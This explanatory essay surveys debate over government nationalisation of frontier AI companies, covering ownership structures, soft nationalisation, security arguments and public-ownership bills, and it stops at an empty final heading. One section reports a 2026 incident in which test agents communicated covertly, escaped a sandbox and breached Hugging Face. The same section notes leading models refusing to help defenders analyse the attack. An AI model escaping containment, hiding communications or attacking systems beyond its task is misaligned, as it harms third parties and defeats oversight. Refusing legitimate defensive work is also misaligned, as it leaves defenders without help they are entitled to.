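# Government nationalisation of frontier AI companies and the case for close partnership

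## What it would mean to nationalise an AI company

Nationalisation means that a government takes over a company's ownership or management, with or without the owners' consent. Governments have done this to railways, coal mines and banks. Since 2023 a growing number of writers, executives and politicians have proposed, predicted or warned against the nationalisation of frontier AI companies. These companies, also called labs, are the few firms able to build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and most of them are American. They sell their models to the public and to businesses, and governments now want the same models for cyber operations, intelligence and military planning.

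A frontier AI company consists of researchers, contracts for computers that often belong to someone else, and a file containing the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Much of this can be moved, unlike a coal mine, and anyone who copies the file has the model. What a government would get by nationalising the company depends on who holds each of these parts now.

### The companies and their legal forms

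OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit still controls it. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation controls the business, OpenAI Group PBC, appoints its whole board and can replace the directors at any time. The business is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. When this structure took effect in October 2025, the Foundation held only 26% of the shares, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. A charity therefore controls the company, although Microsoft is the largest single shareholder. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting the New York Times, puts the Foundation's holding at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including rights to further shares. OpenAI's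 shares do not trade on any exchange, and the company does not plan a listing before 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*.

Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). It too is a public benefit corporation, under Delaware law. Its shares split money from command, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, goes through them class by class:

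- Class A is what the public buys. Each share has one vote, but all of them together never carry more than 49.9% of the total.
- Class F is a single share, which the seven founders hold through a company of their own. It carries 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything shareholders decide, and no right to profits.
- Class T is also a single share without a right to profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with seats for five trustees, holds it and uses it to elect a majority of the board.
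- Class N gives the same claim on profits as Class A and almost no votes. Amazon and Google are among its holders.

A government could therefore buy every Class A share on the market and still lose any vote on which the founders stood together. If it wanted control and did not care about profits, it would seek the F and T shares, which pay nothing. Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the company's rules would still hold directors to its public benefit purpose if an outsider acquired the Class T stock. The founders and employees together could also overrule the trust, according to the blogger thezvi's reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

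Google DeepMind is a unit of Google and has no shares of its own for a government to take. Google's parent is Alphabet, a listed company whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held most of the votes between them. A government would have to take over all of Alphabet, including its search, advertising and cloud businesses, or separate the laboratory from it.

xAI, the maker of the Grok models, raises the same difficulty in a sharper form. Elon Musk merged it into his rocket company SpaceX in 2026, as Reuters' *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO* reported. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, by the cover page of SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and it listed in June 2026. Musk controls 85% of the votes, according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto*, and the US government accounts for a fifth of the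 company's revenue. Washington therefore has a good deal of leverage over the firm as a customer. It also depends on the firm, which makes a hostile takeover awkward.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, is another listed company whose founder, Mark Zuckerberg, holds voting control. It builds its AI inside the main business. It also published the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download, and seizing Meta would not recover those copies.

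### Ownership and control

Share ownership is thus a poor guide to who makes the decisions. Google and Amazon each hold a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the listing price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), but neither can outvote the founders.

Other companies can also hold rights to an AI company's models. Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032, and HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* reports that it covers models built after OpenAI reaches AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. If a government took over OpenAI, Microsoft would still have lawful access to that technology unless the government also cancelled the licence.

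A government that nationalised Anthropic would take on its leases for computing capacity and the bills that go with them, but the suppliers would still own the leased machines. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed itself to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* lists Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI arm among Anthropic's suppliers. SpaceX alone is to receive $1.25 billion a month over three years for capacity at its Colossus data centre in Tennessee, so Anthropic is renting machines from another frontier company.

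The remaining form of control is release authority, the power to decide whether, when and to whom a company makes a model available. It matters more than share ownership for most of the security arguments. At OpenAI it ultimately rests with the charity, the OpenAI Foundation. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned over the company's restructuring, records that the Foundation has approval rights over safety and security decisions and can halt a release. At Anthropic, the board and its managers made these decisions themselves until the summer of 2026, when the US government intervened in one without owning any shares in the company.

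### The ladder of control

*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 essay in the Cairo Review, treats formal seizure as the most extreme in a range of measures. It predicts that the United States will move along this range in four stages.

The lowest level of government involvement is visibility, where government learns what the companies are building through reports, tests of models and disclosure of large computer clusters. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of powerful models to hand over their safety-test results. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put government orders first and direct some industrial production. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the leading companies have since voluntarily let a federal testing centre evaluate their models.

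The next arrangement is conditional permission, in which government has a say over particular releases and over who may use a model. One example is Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, a model with strong abilities in cyber attack and defence. Officials believed that someone had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, so the government directed a temporary restriction on access. Anthropic answered that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. The essay objects that nobody could say who had the authority to settle the matter.

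The third rung is operational integration, in which companies develop models in classified settings, come to depend on defence contracts, and give government priority access to their capacity. Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, to help with cyber operations against China.

The most extreme option is outright takeover. No government has done this to a frontier AI company. The closest thing to an example is a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, which mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. The Cairo Review suggests that Washington would consider a takeover only if lesser measures failed or a crisis struck. Its list of possible triggers includes a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold, a training run that officials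 discover too late, military dependence on the models, and a Chinese breakthrough.

The ladder is useful, but the order of its rungs is only approximate. Anthropic was already working in classified environments, well up the ladder, before anyone restricted Fable 5. It did this work voluntarily, under contract, whereas the 2023 reporting duties on the bottom rung were compulsory. The ladder combines two separate measures, how closely a company works with the state and how far the state can compel it. It also has no natural place for a small shareholding, since a government that owned 5% of a company and had no votes would have less control over it than it had over Fable 5.

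China's government can shape what private AI labs do without owning them, through model registration, data rules, procurement and the allocation of computing power. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering". These tools give the government less reason to seize the labs.

### Soft nationalisation

In 2024 Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, called this middle ground soft nationalisation. It meant a process in which the US government gains increasing control over the frontier companies by using one policy lever after another, as national security seems to require. The group described thirteen sets of levers. Some concern management, from closer oversight to involvement in daily operations. Others limit what a company may develop, whom it may serve and how much computing power it may use. Security levers include vetting staff and controlling what researchers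 may publish, and financial ones include shareholdings and special taxes. The group offered these as a forecast and did not recommend any of them. It thought full nationalisation unlikely because the sums were so large, the labs so entangled with their parent companies and American policymakers so attached to private competition, and because the government could get the particular kinds of control it wanted without owning the companies.

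An early critic objected that officials would overcome these legal and financial obstacles if they came to believe that superintelligence was near and dangerous. That seems right as far as it goes. The forecast then depends on how alarmed Washington becomes, but the concept remains valid either way.

The larger problem with the concept is its breadth. If a cybersecurity rule counts as a lever, then almost any regulation is partial nationalisation, and the term means little. A workable distinction is between general rules and commands to particular companies. Ordinary regulation sets conditions for every company of a certain kind, is subject to court review, and leaves each company to make its own decisions within those conditions. For example, the European Union's new product liability directive makes producers liable for harm from defective software, including AI, but lets them decide what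 to release. Control becomes soft nationalisation when officials can direct what one named company does with a particular model, or can influence the company as a shareholder or indispensable customer. A licensing system would be a borderline case because it applies a general rule through individual approvals. The executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 rejected licensing and set up a voluntary channel for the government to get 30 days of access to models before release.

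Founding a public laboratory also differs from nationalising a company. The European Union is raising money for "AI factories", and India pays for computing power that domestic developers can use (Kalash, 2026, *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*). Such programmes take no one's property. A state that built its own frontier laboratory would add a competitor, and the others could still release what they liked. Advocates of a government-run project intend it to do the frontier work in place of the competing companies.

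### How the debate developed

- **2023:** Charles Jennings, a former AI executive, argues in Politico that only nationalisation can control AI.
- **June 2024:** Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicts that the US government will draw the companies into a single national project.
- **Later in 2024:** Convergence Analysis answers with soft nationalisation.
- **February 2026:** The Pentagon and Anthropic fall out over the limits Anthropic sets on military use of Claude.
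- **March 2026:** Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though Futurism also quotes him as thinking it unlikely on the current path.
- **Early June 2026:** Trump voices interest in public stakes in the leading companies.
- **8 June 2026:** Adam Thierer argues against state control in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
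- **By early July 2026:** Senator Bernie Sanders proposes that the largest AI companies hand half their shares to a public fund; Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) calls it the worst idea he has ever had.
- **By late July 2026:** Press reports have OpenAI discussing a 5% stake for the US government.
- **30 October 2026:** The journalist Spencer Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), calls for seizure.
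- **2 November 2026:** After readers take him to be proposing a bailout, he replies with *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), whose subtitle offers the owners "$20 and bus fare".

People in this debate hold four main positions. Supporters of a government-run project want the state to take control of frontier development for security reasons. Supporters of public ownership want the public to own all or part of the companies, but they disagree on how much. Ackerman would take everything and Sanders would take half, with voting rights, while Altman has suggested 5%, according to Commonplace's *Thanks, Sam, But We Already Have a Stake in OpenAI*. Thierer and others would keep the companies in private hands and free of political control. Supporters of close partnership would also leave ownership and management unchanged, but they want government to give the companies security help, contracts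 or infrastructure in return for early access to the models, the chance to test them and a say in what happens next.

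## The security case for a government-run project

The best-known argument for a government-run project comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI on how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, repeats his account that the company treated his request for outside comments on a safety document as a leak. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays. He also launched an investment fund for AGI, which gave him a financial interest in the technology he described.

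Aschenbrenner's chapter on the role of the state, *IV. The Project*, is mainly a forecast. He writes that he would almost never want government heavily involved in an industry, but that the US government will take charge of frontier AI. His reasons for expecting this are also arguments in favour of it, and they make up the security case.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

The argument starts from the premise that superintelligence would decide wars. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of the series, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War as an example. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, with 292 of its own soldiers and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis killed. He expects billions of automated researchers to compress a century of military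 invention into less than a decade, so that a country one to three years ahead in superintelligence would have a similar advantage. He thinks this would hold even against a nuclear-armed opponent, because better sensors could find its submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage its launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile.

The Gulf War is good evidence of what better weapons can do once an army has them, but much weaker evidence of how quickly a laboratory's ideas become weapons. Aschenbrenner admits that unknown "frictions" could slow this down. The nuclear step in the argument is the most doubtful, since a rival that could still fire a few warheads would still have a deterrent. Still, a government could accept the security case on a weaker premise, that the models are worth stealing and dangerous in the wrong hands.

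The next premise is that companies cannot keep such a system from foreign intelligence services. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner argues that labs need to protect both the model weights and what he calls algorithmic secrets, the technical methods for building the next model. He estimates that stealing the methods alone could be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten times larger.

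He thinks AI companies could become as good at secrecy as quantitative trading firms, which guard methods that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. But he doubts they could withstand a foreign state that made the theft its top priority. He cites an unnamed security expert who thought that China could probably still steal the weights after an all-out private effort, and that only something close to a government project could bring the risk below 10%. The state can vet staff intensively, threaten leakers with prison, guard data centres and draw on the expertise of the National Security Agency. It can also solve an incentive problem. A company that adopts a precaution that slows its research by 10% falls behind its rivals, but the country gains if every company adopts it.

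Aschenbrenner's third premise is that power on this scale needs a lawful chain of command. He finds it absurd that a chief executive or a nonprofit board might control what amounts to the country's most powerful weapon. He argues that courts, the constitution and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained American governments, whereas the AI labs' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". He wants the same chain of command to make the safety decisions. His example is a project whose safety measurements look ambiguous just as intelligence agencies report that China has stolen the weights. Someone must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months, and he thinks ordinary regulation is too slow for such choices. He is "not confident" that a government project would choose well, but he believes startups would do worse.

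A government can control how a weapon is used without controlling the firm that builds it. Aschenbrenner himself notes that private companies make components for nuclear weapons but may never possess an assembled one. A similar arrangement for AI would give the government authority over the release of the most dangerous models while leaving the companies with their current owners.

The last premise is that Washington will step in. Aschenbrenner compares the change of mood he expects with March 2020, when American officials went from dismissing Covid to shutting down the country within weeks. He expects the trigger to be a growing consensus among scientists, together with a frightening demonstration, such as a model that helps novices make biological weapons or hacks critical systems on its own. The discovery of Chinese spies inside the labs might also trigger it. He predicts that the mood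 in Washington will turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and that some form of government project will exist by 2027 or 2028.

He expected this to look more like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin than a seizure, and suggested a joint venture between the government, the labs and the big cloud companies. The labs would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the Senate would confirm the project's senior officials. Once the danger had passed, the companies could return to civilian products, much as Boeing used what it had learned from bombers to build airliners. Soft nationalisation would bring about this kind of government-run project, and shareholders might keep their shares throughout.

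### The forecast by December 2026

Alarm about advanced AI came roughly when predicted. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, August 2024) objected that the case for AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, November 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligence might come as soon as 2027, because AI was speeding up AI research. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had autonomously hacked into another company's systems.

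National security officials have become involved too. In October President Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In November the Justice Department created a task force to protect American AI from foreign states and criminals, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

The government-run project that Aschenbrenner expected has not been created. The labs remain separate competitors, Congress has not voted trillions for a national cluster, and the researchers still work for their companies. When the Justice Department announced its task force, Attorney General Todd Blanche said that "American innovators" would continue to power the technology. Under their arrangement with the White House, the companies regulate themselves. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026)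 reports that they promised to set up internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They also want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to judge whether they are keeping the agreement.

Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to 2028, so it has not failed, but one step in its reasoning looks weaker than it did. He wrote that once officials grasped the danger, a national project would be the "only plausible" response. In 2026 officials saw considerable danger and responded with auditors and a committee instead. His defenders can answer that the atomic bomb effort also began with an ineffective committee, which gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000 after months of waiting. That is true, but by that reasoning almost any half-measure before 2028 would count as a sign that the project is coming.

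### The centralised version

Aschenbrenner left the organisation of his project vague. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a more specific version, which they call the US National Project. Both are from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI. They advise against the project, but describe it because they think the US government may well attempt it.

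In their scenario, the government takes increasingly direct control of American AI development. It might nationalise the companies, back one favoured developer, start its own laboratory or form a partnership that later becomes full control. It absorbs friendly projects and tries to stop other countries from advancing, for example by restricting chip exports. The project then sets AI systems to do AI research, so that each generation speeds up work on the next, a process known as an intelligence explosion. If this succeeds, the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage, a military lead so large that no rival could resist it, and uses that lead to control dangerous AI development everywhere.

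Barnett and Scher list seven ways the plan could fail. The American lead may be too small. Dangerous capabilities may spread to terrorists, or a rival may go to war or sabotage the project. Computing power or research methods may hit a limit. The AI systems may pursue their own goals and escape control. Superintelligence may not deliver a decisive advantage, for instance because it cannot prevent nuclear retaliation. The project's own leaders may abuse their power or be unable to use it. To succeed, the plan must avoid all seven failures, most of which would be catastrophes in themselves.

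They also rate the project against three alternatives. These ratings are the two researchers' judgements, and no measurement lies behind them.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with light government involvement | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Rival states slow each other by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
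| International ability to halt, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

In Barnett and Scher's comparison, the national project carries a lower risk of misuse than leaving the companies alone, because fewer people could get hold of the most dangerous models, but it makes two other risks worse. It does no better than private competition on loss of control, their main concern. They acknowledge that a single project would be easier to stop than several companies, and that its leaders might use it to enforce a halt if they saw the danger in time.

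### Ending private training without a seizure

A government could become the only developer of frontier models without buying or confiscating any shares in AI companies, as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) explains in a footnote to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. The Defense Production Act lets the US president put government orders first and control the distribution of materials, services and facilities essential to national defence. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, so if the president directed those chips to a government project, no one else would have enough to train a competing model.

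The companies would keep their shareholders, offices and existing models, but they would lose the means to build the next generation. A lab that rents its machines, as Anthropic does, would be especially exposed, because the government could give its orders to the machines' owner. Hastings-Woodhouse calls the result a de facto ban on private frontier training. She adds that lawyers dispute whether a president could do this without Congress or the courts, even though the text of the act appears to allow it.

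The government's monopoly might also weaken over time. Barnett and Scher warn that the amount of computing used to train a model is a poor guide to how dangerous it is, because better methods keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability. The government would have to reserve more and more of the country's chips, or accept that outsiders could eventually build the kinds of models it had tried to keep to itself.

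Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AI development. She asks what would make such a project less dangerous if it happened, and proposes seven safeguards, which she developed with the help of interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance:

- **Reporting:** Technical teams report to the leadership at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability. Staff who disagree can put their case to a panel through a representative who keeps their name secret.
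- **Pauses:** Any technical employee can have a training run stopped by going to one designated colleague, who does not interact with the model and so cannot fall under its influence. A longer pause needs more senior approval. The president can also order a halt.
- **A board with binding powers:** Civilian experts must approve, by more than a simple majority, each move to a new stage, such as using a model inside the project or giving it access to more systems.
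- **Audit and risk monitoring:** One team checks whether the project follows its own rules. Another estimates the chance of catastrophe at each stage, and has no part in managing the risk.
- **A geopolitics division:** It tracks rival projects and prepares for crises such as theft of the weights, a military threat or an attempt by insiders to seize power.
- **A verification project:** A national laboratory develops ways to check whether countries are keeping an agreement to limit AI.
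- **Limits on automated research:** The board decides how much authority AI systems may have when they do the project's research.

Under her rules on pauses, the technical team must make a positive case that a model is safe before moving on. She doubts that anyone can yet make such a case for systems much more advanced than today's, and concludes that the project would probably have to stop at some point.

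The legal shortcut in her footnote could undermine her safeguards. The board would get its powers from an act of Congress, but a president who relied on the Defense Production Act could have the project running before Congress had voted on any board, and would then have little reason to ask for one. If Congress wants a board that can overrule the project's leaders, it therefore needs to create the board before the project has its monopoly.

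### Whether the state would guard the models better

The clearest test of private containment came in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models in a sandbox, a test environment meant to cut them off from the internet. It had turned off some of their safeguards to see the full extent of that ability. OpenAI says in its technical report that the models, which could act on their own, began to exchange messages through a system for storing software packages. They then used a previously unknown flaw in that system to get out, found login details exposed online, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were trying to do well on the test, and nobody had told them to attack a real company.

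*OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, took full administrative control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July. There had been earlier signs, as agents had used the same package system to communicate in May and had caused it to fail in early July.

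This was a different problem from the one Aschenbrenner described, because the models escaped, rather than a spy breaking in to steal the weights. But a company that took more than a week to notice its own agents attacking another firm would probably have trouble spotting a careful intelligence service. OpenAI says in its defence that the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. That offers its customers some reassurance, but the most capable models are first used inside the company, under the research conditions that failed.

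A government would not necessarily have contained the agents. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, said that both labs and government evaluators needed ways to contain such agents, monitor them and warn their victims. "None exist today," she added, according to Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026). Aschenbrenner and Hastings-Woodhouse both want air-gapped data centres, which have no connection to outside networks. An air gap would have closed the route the agents took, but a private company can build one too, and a regulator can require it to. The incident is therefore strong evidence for stricter containment but rather weak evidence for government ownership.

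The attack also exposed a drawback of restricting access to the best models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, to analyse the attack because the leading American models could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and refused to process the data. Its co-founder Thomas Wolf said that defenders need tools close to the frontier within hours. A secret national project would have to lend out its models quickly or leave other victims in the same position. Matt Suiche, an engineer at the security company Tolmo, said his firm's agents already got similar results without the latest models. If he is right, a project that controlled only the frontier labs could not control part of this danger.

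The state's record of keeping secrets is mixed, as Aschenbrenner concedes. His list of successful espionage operations includes the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government. This example weakens his argument more than he acknowledges, because vetting is one of the main advantages he claims for the state, and the thieves took the records that vetting produces. Croxton notes that a hacktivist group has more recently claimed to have obtained records from the Department of Homeland Security.

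Neither theft settles the comparison, because Aschenbrenner wants the project protected like a nuclear weapons site, and nobody expects a personnel database to be guarded that closely. Nuclear security is itself an imperfect precedent, since Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project. Outsiders also cannot know how many thefts the most secret sites have prevented or failed to notice.

Neither the public nor the private sector yet has the level of security that the argument calls for. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, defines five levels of security for model weights. The fifth is meant to stop most top-priority operations by the strongest states. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a summary of a talk, puts most labs at level two or three and estimates that level five could take five years of research and development. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent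 AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes the security needed as greater than any the world has seen. According to *Implications of the AI security gap*, such measures would considerably slow research, including safety research.

A government that took over the labs in 2027 and started from their present level might not reach level five until 2032, but Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence by 2030. He saw this difficulty in 2024, when he urged the labs to start a crash programme immediately. A government takeover would not remove the weaknesses in the hardware either. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project built from existing components could give China hidden access to its data centres. Moving the supply chain to the United States would take years.

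There is broad agreement that the companies need the state's help. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 20 specialists and leaders from industry and government, and concluded that no single company can handle state attackers. But they recommend partnership, in the form of classified warnings, staff vetting, and public money for protections that no firm could justify commercially. Three of them work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI labs and could profit from the advice, as they disclose. The government already applies security clearances and secrecy laws to employees of private defence contractors, so it could extend most of the powers on Aschenbrenner's list to the labs without owning them.

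### One project or several

One objection to centralisation is that a spy, a saboteur or a bad director could ruin the whole national effort, with no competing lab to carry on or notice the mistake. How serious this is depends on the kind of failure. Suppose four labs each have a 20% chance of having their weights stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%, compared with 20% for a single project with the same security. But if each lab instead has a 20% chance of being crippled by sabotage or mismanagement, again independently, the chance that all four fail together is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, compared with 20% for the single project.

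The numbers are invented, and real failures are not independent because the labs use much of the same hardware and software, but the pattern should still hold. A thief needs to succeed at only one lab, so centralisation reduces the risk of theft as long as the project is at least as well guarded as the labs it replaces. But it increases the risks from sabotage, paralysis and poor judgement.

Supporters of centralisation reply that competition between labs makes each of them less careful. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A single project could set one threshold for pausing and keep to it, without the risk that another American company would ignore it and take the lead. Aschenbrenner similarly says that the country may need to "spend some of our lead" on safety, which competing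 labs could do only if they all agreed.

This is the best argument for one project over several, and it does not depend on officials being more competent than the companies. But a single project would remove only the commercial race. It would exist to stay ahead of China, and Barnett and Scher expect that pressure to make a long pause very difficult. They argue that safety problems take time to notice and more time to solve, so a rushed project would solve only the easy ones.

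## The case for public ownership

The security case depends on who can best guard a dangerous model. Supporters of public ownership ask instead who should profit from AI and who should decide how companies develop and use it. These two questions can be settled separately, since a government can own shares that pay well but carry hardly any votes, or hold a veto without earning anything.

### Confiscation without payment

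Spencer Ackerman makes the simplest proposal, which is to seize the companies and pay the owners nothing. He treats this as a matter of sovereignty, because a handful of owners hold what he calls a weapon of mass destruction and the public cannot see inside their laboratories. He cites Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Ackerman thinks the companies may be building something that will cause human extinction if such forecasts are sincere, and are committing fraud to inflate their value if the forecasts are sales talk.

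The second possibility gives little support to his case. If the forecasts are sales talk, the state would be confiscating an overpriced software business when it could prosecute fraud instead. The complaint that outsiders cannot see what happens inside the companies is a good one, but it is a better argument for a right of inspection than for seizure.

Ackerman also objects to a draft bill that Anthropic backs. By his account, regulators could block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage. He describes this as permission to cause any lesser harm. A threshold for blocking a release in advance does not permit lesser harms, although 50 casualties does seem high.

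After Ackerman's first column, a reader told him that France had paid heavily for the companies it nationalised in the 1980s. He replied that he wanted nothing of the kind and named the Defense Production Act as the means. That act covers production and supply rather than ownership, and the Constitution's just compensation rule would stand in the way of a seizure without payment. For now, he wants only to get the American left comfortable with talk of taking industries from their owners.

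### National laboratories after a crash

In August 2026, security technologist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders proposed that the US nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic, but only after the stock market rejects them (*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*). They doubt that the business can be profitable. A frontier model is expensive to train and loses its value within months, when a newer one appears. The best models perform similarly, which keeps prices down, and Chinese and open-source developers give away models that are only a few months behind.

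If investors lose faith, Schneier and Sanders want the government to take over both companies. Research and product development would go to public agencies modelled on the national laboratories and overseen by Congress. Computing would become a utility like water or electricity, with local or regional ownership and regulated charges. Executives and investors would get no generous payout. Staff would move to civil-service pay and could leave if they objected.

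Investors have not lost confidence so far, and Anthropic listed in November at about $1.5 trillion. Even after a crash, a takeover might not be cheap, because the government would take on Anthropic's $895 billion of purchase and lease commitments unless a bankruptcy court reduced them first.

The argument is also in tension with itself, because if free models do nearly the same job a few months later, the public would lose little when the two labs closed. Schneier and Sanders answer that the growth in usage shows how many people would miss the products. They could give a better answer by responding to a reader who commented that government should stay out because someone would buy the pieces. The likely buyers are the largest technology companies, and Schneier and Sanders consider the concentration of power in those companies the most urgent risk from AI.

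### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to take a half stake in AI companies while they are still valuable. On 18 June 2026 he introduced a bill for a one-time tax that the companies would pay in shares. A government-held public wealth fund would own the shares and use its returns for the public.

He argues that when a public resource creates wealth, the public should share in it. The findings at the start of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* describe AI as a public resource because companies trained their models on books, songs, journalism, code and conversations produced by hundreds of millions of people.

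This is a reasonable argument for some public claim on the profits. It is less clear why the claim should belong only to Americans, since people all over the world wrote the training data. The argument also doesn't support any particular percentage. The senator told the Associated Press that half was "the best that we could do at the moment" (*Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership*, 2026).

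The text of the bill is more specific than most accounts of it:

- **Who pays:** Any company that takes more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations.
- **What they pay:** Enough newly issued shares, in every class, to give the fund half of the company. When a company later issues shares to investors or staff, it must give the fund an equal number.
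- **Who votes the shares:** A commission of seven. The president appoints them, with the Senate's consent, from lists that the Senate majority leader draws up for four seats and the House speaker for three. No more than four may belong to one party, and the president may remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.
- **Board seats:** As many as the fund's shares entitle it to elect. The senator had earlier promised "an equal representation on each company's board", a line that Schneier and Nathan Sanders quote in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026).
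- **Break-up:** Companies have 90 days to separate their AI business from everything else they do.

The break-up rule would separate Google DeepMind from Alphabet and xAI from SpaceX. Read literally, it would also force Amazon and Google to give up their stakes in Anthropic, because no company with another line of business could hold shares in an AI company.

The tax would reach well beyond the frontier labs. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, which implies that the taxed companies are worth $14 trillion. Half of Anthropic at its listing value would be worth $750 billion, or about a ninth of the fund. Most of the money would have to come from other companies, such as chipmakers and data-centre owners.

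The tax on later share issues could be expensive for the labs, because a company that sold a new share to an investor would also have to give one to the fund for free. Raising a given sum would therefore dilute existing owners about twice as much as it does now. OpenAI and Anthropic both lose money and need to raise enormous amounts, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*.

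The promised payments would also be difficult to fund. The senator's office says a 5% annual dividend could give every American more than $1,000. That would cost about $350 billion a year, but the bill specifies that the fund need not sell any shares to make the payments. If the money came from company dividends instead, and the fund owned half of each company, the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year in total. The senator also says the public cannot lose money if the bubble bursts. The Treasury would have paid nothing for the shares, but the annual payments would shrink if the shares lost value.

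The bill would give the public more control than a normal shareholding. The fund's directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and nobody could sue them for putting those goals ahead of profit. But another clause forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate the conduct of competing companies. Senator Sanders wants the public to have "the ability to slow it down", and the obvious way to slow AI down is for all the leading companies to slow down together. A court might well decide that the commission could not vote for a joint slowdown.

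The bill is unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress, as Roll Call (2026) noted when the text appeared. The published text has no bill number. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

### The smaller stakes under discussion

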